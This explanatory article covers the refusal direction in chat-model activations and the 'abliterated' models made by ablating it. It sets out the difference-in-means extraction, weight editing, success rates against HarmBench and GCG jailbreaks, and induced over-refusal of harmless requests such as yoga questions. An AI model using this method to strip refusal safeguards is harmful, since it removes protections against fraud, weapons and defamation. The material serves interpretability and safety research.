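# The refusal direction in language models and the abliterated models made by removing it

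## What is refusal in a chat model, and what is a direction in its activations?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to answer requests in conversation. They usually also train it to turn down some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon, which researchers call refusal. Much of this behaviour appears to depend on a single pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a pattern, the refusal direction, in each of 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Anyone with a copy of a model can make the erasure permanent by editing its parameters,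 and users of open models call the result an abliterated model.

Chat models also decline requests for other reasons, such as lacking the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two behaviours. Developers usually teach them at different stages of training and with different data, so a difference in how a model represents them may reflect only how they were taught. To reduce this problem, the paper trains models on both kinds of refusal under controlled conditions. Below, "refusal" means declining a harmful request unless otherwise stated.

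### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, developers run a language model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The result, called a base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. It outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, outputs only the name and the dates of his two terms.

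Post-training creates the difference between the two. Lambert divides it into three stages. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies and train it with the same next-token objective as before, but only on the tokens of the reply. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two whole replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model to predict those comparisons, then uses that model's scores to adjust the chat model. The newest stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, lists the same stages in the same order.

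Models learn to refuse mainly through the first two. According to Young (2025) in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, developers usually put examples of refusals in the instruction data, then reinforce the behaviour with preference comparisons. Some use a variant called constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own replies against a written list of principles. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs of replies without a separate scoring model.

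Training a model to refuse can take little data. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), the training set for one refusal experiment consists of 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 benign instructions with helpful answers. The benign examples are there to counter over-refusal. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes that safety training can make a model refuse safe requests too, and that developers counter this by mixing in ordinary prompts with useful replies. Released models learn from far larger collections, but safety can still be a small part of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 mix of about 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the instruction examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of the preference pairs (roughly 1.5%).

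*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through these stages. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, an automated judge rated 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, against 3.0% after instruction tuning and 3.9% for the final chat model. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Instruction tuning therefore produced nearly all of the reduction, and preference tuning raised the rate again. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, and a base model that rambles may give little, so the other 61% of the base model's SORRY-Bench answers were not necessarily refusals.

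Some chat models refuse less reliably. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a benchmark of harmful requests. The reason is hard to establish because the model's developers, like most, have not disclosed their safety training.

When models refuse, they tend to use much the same words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe instructions from two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The replies to harmful instructions overlapped with one another far more than the replies to safe ones did. The paper suggests that such a narrow behaviour may be easy to learn and equally easy for later training to overwrite. It also seems plausible that a simple internal trigger produces this behaviour, although stock phrasing alone proves nothing about the mechanism.

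### What published weights allow

When a company serves a model over the internet, users send and receive text, while the company keeps the model's parameters, also called weights. The company can also add other safeguards. Young mentions guardrail models such as Llama Guard, which are separate programs that screen the model's input and output. The developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters, so the user runs the whole system and decides whether to use a filter. Latif and colleagues conclude that an open model has to be safe without a filter, since its developers cannot count on users to add one.

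The effects of refusal training are in the weights, so they are included in the published file, but anyone who has the file can change the weights. Fine-tuning changes them, and according to Lambert, a substantial share of fine-tuning for AI applications starts from chat models that have already gone through post-training. A company that adapts a model to its own customer records needs the same access to the weights as a user who wants to remove refusal.

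Researchers also need access to a model's weights, because without it they can't check the model for a refusal direction. Only the companies that own closed models have that access. *Before Retrieval Begins* tests how often GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 go along with harmful requests, which anyone can measure from the models' replies, but it analyzes internal mechanisms only in models with open weights.

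### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds tokens marking where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Arditi and colleagues focus on the activations at the template tokens after the request, which they call post-instruction tokens. At that point the model has processed the entire request but has not yet begun its answer. These tokens are also the same in every prompt, which makes the activations easier to compare.

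The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each token's list separately. Neither block replaces the list that it receives. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Arditi and colleagues write the two steps as

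$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the list for the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and the subscript $1{:}i$ shows that attention can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The tilde marks the list halfway through the layer. The equations leave out some details, such as rescaling the numbers before each block. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

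*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Each block "reads" from the stream by taking it as input and "writes" to it by adding its output, and what it writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. The numbers in the stream are activations, which change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same until somebody edits them.

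The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues explain why there is little reason to expect any one number in the residual stream, such as the 300th, to always track one recognisable thing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have a model that behaves identically even though every number in the list is different. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve every number in the list.

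### Projection, orthogonality and rank

A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. A unit vector has length one, so it specifies only a direction. The projection of a vector $\mathbf{x}$ onto a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$, measures how strongly $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The projection is positive when $\mathbf{x}$ points partly along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and negative when it points partly in the opposite direction.

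If $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection of $\mathbf{x}$ onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The part of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is therefore $2\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1.2, 1.6)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The projection of this remainder onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, which means the two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. Directional ablation, the erasure that Arditi and colleagues used, is the same subtraction in a space of thousands of dimensions. It removes the part of a vector that lies along one direction without changing the part orthogonal to it.

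Two directions chosen at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this weakens some earlier claims in the field, because the directions for two concepts may be nearly orthogonal by chance.

A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, and most of a transformer's weights are in matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. The matrix $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top$, which picks out the part of a vector along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, has rank one because its output is always a multiple of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The permanent version of the erasure changes each matrix it modifies by a rank-one amount, the smallest possible change by this measure.

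### The linear representation hypothesis

None of this geometry would be of much use if directions in the residual stream had no connection with anything recognisable. The linear representation hypothesis holds that they often do. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. In the classic example, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" runs roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so that the shared direction can stand for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which an activation is simply the sum of one vector for each concept present:

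$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{c}_i$$

If that were exactly right, one could delete a concept by subtracting its vector.

How far the linear representation hypothesis is right depends on the version. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes the hypothesis as a family of claims. The strong form has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single straight line can capture. The weak form survives such cases only because it is so hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature is not one of those the claim covers.

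Lee and colleagues propose that researchers drop the general question and ask about one feature at a time, in a specific model, at a specific place in that model and on a specific dataset. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and used a linear classifier to recover the state of the board from its activations. Accuracy was only 62–75% when they first labelled the pieces black or white, but reached 99% when they used "mine" and "yours" instead. The activations did encode the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its colour. The general hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for a refusal direction, but it does not show that one exists.

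### Reading an activation and changing it

A classifier like the one used on the Othello model is called a linear probe. It finds a direction along which activations differ according to some label. A researcher can also find a direction by subtracting the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another, which is how Arditi and colleagues obtained their candidate directions. Both methods read activations without altering them, so the result is a correlation.

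Such correlations can mislead in two ways. First, the direction may mix in something other than the intended concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a body of text in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on it to detect French could partly detect whether a passage is about men. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and vocabulary, so a direction that separates them may have little to do with refusal. Second, the model may not use the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it to produce the output, and a probe can detect only the first.

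To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation along that direction while the model runs, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes as predicted. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and adding it where it would normally be weak tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. If both tests give the predicted result, they show that the direction has a causal part in the behaviour, but not what it represents inside the model.

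By 2024 researchers had found directions for concepts such as truth, sentiment, humour and harmlessness, and had used some of them to steer what models wrote. It was less obvious that refusal would have a direction, because it comes out of several rounds of training, it covers requests as different as forging a document and making a nerve agent, and the training objective doesn't require it to be stored in one place. Arditi and colleagues asked whether refusal nevertheless depends on a single direction in each model, so that removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

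## How was the refusal direction found, and what did the first experiments show?

Before studying the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues tried to find the refusal circuit, the specific components of a model that recognise a harmful request and pass that result along until the model writes an apology. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that previewed their paper, they write that this approach gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight into refusal. In a later comment on the post, the project's supervisor calls the single direction a fallback idea that Andy Arditi put together from partial results.

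### The search for a circuit

The search began with *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), in which Arditi and Oscar Obeso studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. Every request had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending with a harmful object such as a bomb or a virus, or a harmless one such as a pie or a teddy bear. Because the rest of the wording stayed the same, differences in the model's activations were more likely to come from the harmfulness of the object. They measured refusal by subtracting the model's score for "Sure" as the next token from its score for "Sorry".

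Their main tool was activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request and saves its activations, then runs it on a harmless request, such as how to make a pie, and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now refuses, those activations are enough to trigger a refusal. Arditi and Obeso traced much of the effect to six attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in layers 5 to 10, at a single template token after the request. When they patched only those six heads, the model added warnings to its reply about the pie. When they also doubled the heads' contributions, it refused outright, for instance declining to help with a quilt because somebody might make one for a drug lord.

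Arditi and Obeso also tried the reverse, switching off the six heads during harmful requests and, separately, replacing their outputs with those from harmless requests. The model still refused strongly, so it evidently had other ways of triggering a refusal.

Subtracting a vector worked better. For each of the six heads, the researchers calculated the average output on the harmful requests minus the average output on the harmless ones. The differences pointed in similar directions, so the researchers averaged them into one vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at the same token and layers made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it made the model begin to answer a request about a biological weapon. These were single examples from one model, without success rates, but they showed the main idea of the later paper.

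Other researchers had come close to the same result. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which finds high-level concepts in a model's activations and changes them. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* recounts that they found directions for harmfulness in a model called Vicuna 13B, and that adding one made the model refuse 8 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. Their paper has no results on suppressing refusal, but they had also released a code demonstration that suppressed it by subtracting the vector. Also in 2023, Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which takes a direction from pairs of contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering along their refusal direction changed which option the model picked, but it did not reliably stop the model from refusing in open-ended replies. Nina Rimsky had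 been a mentor for the Llama 2 experiments and became a coauthor of the 2024 paper.

By 2024, researchers had already steered models with vectors and made them refuse more. The supervisor commented that people often wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering vectors. But nobody had yet shown that removing one direction would reliably switch off refusal in many different models.

By April 2024 the team had stopped looking for a refusal circuit and adopted a simpler hypothesis. Very different harmful requests, such as one for malware and one for a defamatory article, might all cause the model to form the same intermediate feature, and the model might refuse whenever that feature is present. They could test this by erasing the feature and by injecting it. The team also suggested why circuit analysis had revealed so little. Recent research indicated that fine-tuning changes a model's weights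 only slightly and mostly shifts its activations towards regions that already produce the desired behaviour. A model that learned to refuse in this way might not contain a separate refusal circuit.

Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June 2024 and revised it that October. It appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024.

### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The method requires harmful prompts and harmless prompts but no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues drew the harmful prompts from four existing collections: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each kind, the validation prompts, to choose among the candidates. They removed any prompts that overlapped with those used later for testing.

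They ran the model on the 128 harmful prompts and recorded the residual stream at every layer and at each template token after the request. They averaged these activations over the prompts, then did the same for the harmless set. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the two averages are

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

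where $t$ is a prompt, $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two training sets, and $|D|$ is the number of prompts in a set. The difference-in-means vector is

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and their average was $(4, 5)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$. Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, which is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

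The calculation produces one candidate for every combination of layer and token position, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidates. To choose one, the researchers measured refusal by the probability that the model's reply would start with a typical refusal opening, such as "I", which was faster than generating and grading full replies for every candidate. They used this measure to check how much ablating a candidate reduced refusal on the harmful validation prompts, and whether adding it caused refusal on the harmless ones. They also measured how much ablating it changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, because they did not want a direction that disrupted everything.

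They rejected candidates that didn't induce refusal or that changed the outputs on harmless prompts too much, along with all candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that late in the network may correspond to a particular output word, so removing it could stop the model from writing "I" without affecting what caused it to refuse. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 10 of 18 in Gemma 2B, well before the layers that determine the output word.

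Choosing the best of many candidates can make a method look better than it is, so the separate test prompts matter. The induction test raises a further concern, because the researchers had kept only directions that induced refusal on the validation prompts. But the April version of the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, selected directions purely by how well removing them suppressed refusal, and those directions still induced refusal when added. The link between the two effects therefore does not seem to be a product of the selection rule.

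### Erasing the direction and adding it

To erase the direction, Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation, which as a formula is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

In the earlier worked example, this erasure turned $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every token and every layer, once after the attention block and once after the MLP block. If they had erased the direction at only one layer, later blocks could have written it back into the residual stream. Because they erased it everywhere, no block could read anything along it.

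Directional ablation makes the average harmful prompt identical to the average harmless one at the place where the researcher measured them. In the example, the harmful average $(4, 5)$ has a projection of 6.4, and subtracting $6.4\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (3.84, 5.12)$ leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$. The harmless average $(1, 1)$ has a projection of 1.4, and subtracting $1.4\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.84, 1.12)$ also leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$. The same happens in any number of dimensions, because the averages differ only along $\mathbf{r}$. Individual prompts still differ in the other directions, so the model can still distinguish a question about explosives from one about baking.

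To induce refusal they used activation addition, which adds the whole difference-in-means vector, including its length:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(l)\prime} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathbf{r}^{(l)}$$

They made this change at every token, but only at the layer the vector came from. In the example, adding $(3, 4)$ to the harmless average gives $(4, 5)$, the harmful average. Adding it to $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$ gives $(5, 5)$ and raises the projection from 2 to 7. In the April version, they had instead set every prompt's projection to the average for harmful prompts, which would be 6.4 here. The two rules worked about equally well because most harmless prompts already had a projection close to zero.

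This also helps explain why ablation suppressed refusal better than subtracting the vector, as earlier researchers had done. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the direction it contains. If you subtract $(3, 4)$ from the harmless average in the example, you get $(-2, -3)$, which may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Ablation removes only the component that is present, so an activation with a projection near zero hardly changes. It also doesn't require researchers to tune a strength setting.

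### Results in 13 models

The researchers tested five families of open-weight chat models: Qwen at 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Yi at 6 and 34 billion, Gemma at 2 and 7 billion, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. They classed Gemma and the two Llama families as trained for safety with preference optimization, and Qwen and Yi as trained for it with fine-tuning. The effect therefore did not depend on one company's training method.

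Arditi and colleagues tested the removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, whose ten categories include disinformation, fraud, malware, physical harm and privacy. The models wrote up to 512 tokens per reply and always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt would always give the same answer. They graded the replies with two scores. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, classified as safe.

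The refusal score, which matches phrases from a list, can miss refusals in unusual words and can't tell gibberish from a real answer. The safety score catches some of these cases, since an incoherent reply probably contains nothing harmful, but it depends on another model classifying replies correctly. If the refusal score fell while the safety score stayed high, the models would have stopped using the listed phrases without giving harmful help.

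Both scores fell when the direction was ablated. The models had refused nearly all the requests, but now they refused far fewer and produced unsafe replies. In Llama-3 8B the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01. Llama-3 70B normally declined to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but with its direction ablated it wrote one as a sensational news story about an invented president. The replies were fluent, and the permanently edited models scored about as well as the originals on most general benchmarks.

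The induction test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca that the models normally answered. With the vector added, the models refused them. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that the same model refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. Both responses identified the subject correctly but attributed a nonexistent harm to the request. The vector may cause the model to represent the request as harmful, or it may cause a refusal for which the model then generates a reason.

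In the April post, the team also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. This direction was enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched the difference between the two groups' average activations. The team called this strong evidence that the model represents refusal in one dimension. That claim seems too strong, because the separation shows only a correlation, as a probe would. The evidence for a causal role comes from ablation and addition.

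### The system prompt and the claim of necessity

Arditi and colleagues' own results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, complicate their claim that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". HarmBench contains 159 standard harmful requests and a classifier that checks whether a reply carries out the request. The attack success rate is the share of requests that are carried out. For this comparison, the researchers used models whose weights had been edited to remove the direction, which has the same effect as ablating it while the model runs.

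HarmBench's rules require each model to run with its default system prompt, text the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues also ran the edited models without a system prompt. The table gives attack success rates for the six models they tested. The last column covers GCG, an attack that uses optimization to find, for each request, a string of characters that makes the model comply.

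| Model | Original, default prompt | Edited, default prompt | Edited, no system prompt | Original with GCG, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

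On the Qwen models, one edit for all requests worked about as well as a separate GCG search for each request. On Llama 2 with its default system prompt, the edit did worse than GCG at every size. Without the system prompt, the edit's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 22.6% to 79.9% (36 requests to 127). On Qwen 7B, the rate fell slightly, from 79.2% to 74.8%, a difference of seven requests that probably means little.

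Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables the refusal Llama 2 learned in training but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including the one in its default system prompt to avoid harmful content. Qwen's system prompt is much shorter and contains no such guidance. The system prompt prevented about 72% of the successes in Llama-2 7B, 89% in the 13B model and 93% in the 70B model. This fits the explanation, since larger models tend to be better at following instructions, but three models are not much evidence.

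In a further test with 12 system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0% for the edited Llama-2 7B and 76.7% for the edited Qwen 7B. The wording of Qwen's default prompt may therefore not fully explain the difference between the two models. Llama 2 may be more influenced by its system prompt, whatever the prompt contains.

These results contradict the claim that the direction is necessary, if "necessary" means that a model cannot refuse without it. The edit prevents every part of the model from writing along the direction, so whatever restrained Llama 2 when it had its system prompt did not depend on that direction. Some of the failures were probably not refusals, since a reply also fails on HarmBench if it is off-topic or too poor to count. But the same edited Llama-2 7B gave failing replies to only 32 requests without the system prompt and 123 with it, and poor answers are unlikely to explain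 such a difference. Attack success rates cannot show whether the model was following the system prompt as it would any other instruction, or whether the prompt activated another learned refusal mechanism in a direction that the extraction did not capture.

The results support the narrower claim that these models' trained tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on one direction when no system prompt tells them to refuse. This is often the relevant case for a published model because, as Arditi and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can also leave out the system prompt. The system prompt that lowered the figures for Llama 2 therefore offers little protection against a person who wants harmful answers.

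Even in that case, removal can be partial. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama-2 13B and 70B failed on more than a third of the HarmBench requests. A later replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), took a direction from layer 11 of its model and ablated it throughout. This removed most of the refusals, reducing the share of harmful requests refused from 68% to 20%. The model refused no benign requests before or after the change.

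The claim that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal has better support, but sufficiency is also easier to show. Adding the vector makes models refuse harmless requests, but this is a strong intervention. It shifts every token, including those the model is writing, by the full distance between the average harmless and the average harmful prompt. An earlier intervention on only six attention heads at one token had already made Llama 2 refuse to discuss quilts. There may be many ways to make a model refuse, and finding one that works does not show that the model normally refuses that way. The removal experiments are better evidence of how models normally refuse because they interfere with refusals that the model produces by itself.

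### What the authors left open

Arditi and colleagues present their paper as an existence proof that each model they examined has a refusal direction. They do not claim to have found the best way to extract it. Their method relies on heuristics, including the choice of template tokens, the cut-off for the last layers and the shortcut for measuring refusal. A better method might find a direction whose removal suppresses refusal more completely or disturbs the model less. If so, some of the refusals that remained after their edit may be due to a poor estimate of the direction rather than a second mechanism.

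The researchers also tested only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. They warned that their findings might not apply to proprietary models or to larger models trained by other methods.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* also states that the researchers do not understand how a model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request, or how its later layers turn the direction into the words of a refusal. The experiments intervene between these two steps, so the circuit that Arditi and Obeso first set out to find remained largely unknown.

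The authors also do not claim to know what the direction represents. They call it the refusal direction for convenience and say it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. The training data are not enough to tell, because the harmful prompts were also the ones that the models refused, so an average over them mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that steering a model along its refusal direction may not change its judgment of whether a request is harmful.

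## Does the direction stand for harm, for refusal or for something else?

The harmful and harmless prompts used to find the refusal direction differ in topic, as well as in how harmful they are and whether the model refuses them. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, a forum post whose author reproduced the experiment, notes that the harmful prompts are usually compared with safe prompts on unrelated topics.

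The additive picture of an activation, as a sum of one vector for each concept present, shows what the subtraction does with these differences. Suppose concept $i$ has the vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ and appears in a share $p_i$ of the harmful prompts and a share $q_i$ of the harmless ones. The difference-in-means is then

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i$$

A concept that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Subject, danger and refusal differ between the sets, so all of them can contribute to $\mathbf{r}$. Ablation and addition show that $\mathbf{r}$ as a whole affects refusal, but not which part of it causes the effect.

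A researcher can remove a term from the sum by choosing the prompts differently. Arditi and Obeso's early Llama 2 requests differed only in the object to be made, which largely removed differences in subject. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. For example, it pairs a request for a letter inciting violence against a group with a request for one encouraging peace. To remove refusal instead, a researcher can compare harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* cites a finding by Siu and colleagues that the vector from this comparison, taken at the last template token, may not induce refusal effectively. It should have done so if harmfulness were what caused refusal at that token.

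### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The main experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compare two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last template token after it. The model has read the whole request by both points. When the researchers left out the template tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The models may form part of the decision to refuse while processing the template, but the drop could also occur because a prompt without a template is unlike the conversations they were trained on.

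To find out what each position encodes, the researchers needed prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. They used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. They then measured whether the activation $\mathbf{h}$ for each of these prompts lay closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

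$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the projection of one vector onto another after scaling both to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

At the last token of the request, most harmful requests that the model accepted had positive scores and most harmless requests that it refused had negative scores, so the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

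Each position therefore gives a different direction. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, taken from the end of the template. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it caused refusals 94% of the time, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it caused them every time. The harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models.

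Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers designed a task in which models would use one word to judge a request harmful and the opposite word to refuse. They showed the models a request and asked them to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

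Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model decline in ordinary conversation but say "Certainly" here, which fits a change in the model's assessment of the request better than a push towards negative words. The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive. Adding it may push the model towards "No" whatever the question, and "No" was already the right answer for harmless requests, so a change in the assessment of harm could have gone unnoticed. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it does not rule out that the refusal direction also carries some information about harm.

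### Registering harm while complying

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it should sometimes comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. The researchers tested this with three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get a model to accept a request it would normally refuse. They averaged the score above over all layers at the end of the request and classified a prompt as harmful if the average was positive. For jailbreaks that add an optimized string of characters, they classified 100% of the prompts as harmful in Llama 2, 91% in Llama 3 and 100% in Qwen2, even though the models had complied. For prompts that use persuasion to present the request as legitimate, the figures were only 41.6%, 65% and 75% respectively. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to affect refusal alone, while persuasion often changes how the model represents the request.

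Among plain harmful requests that the models had accepted, the test recognised 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have accepted many of these requests because they did not represent them as harmful.

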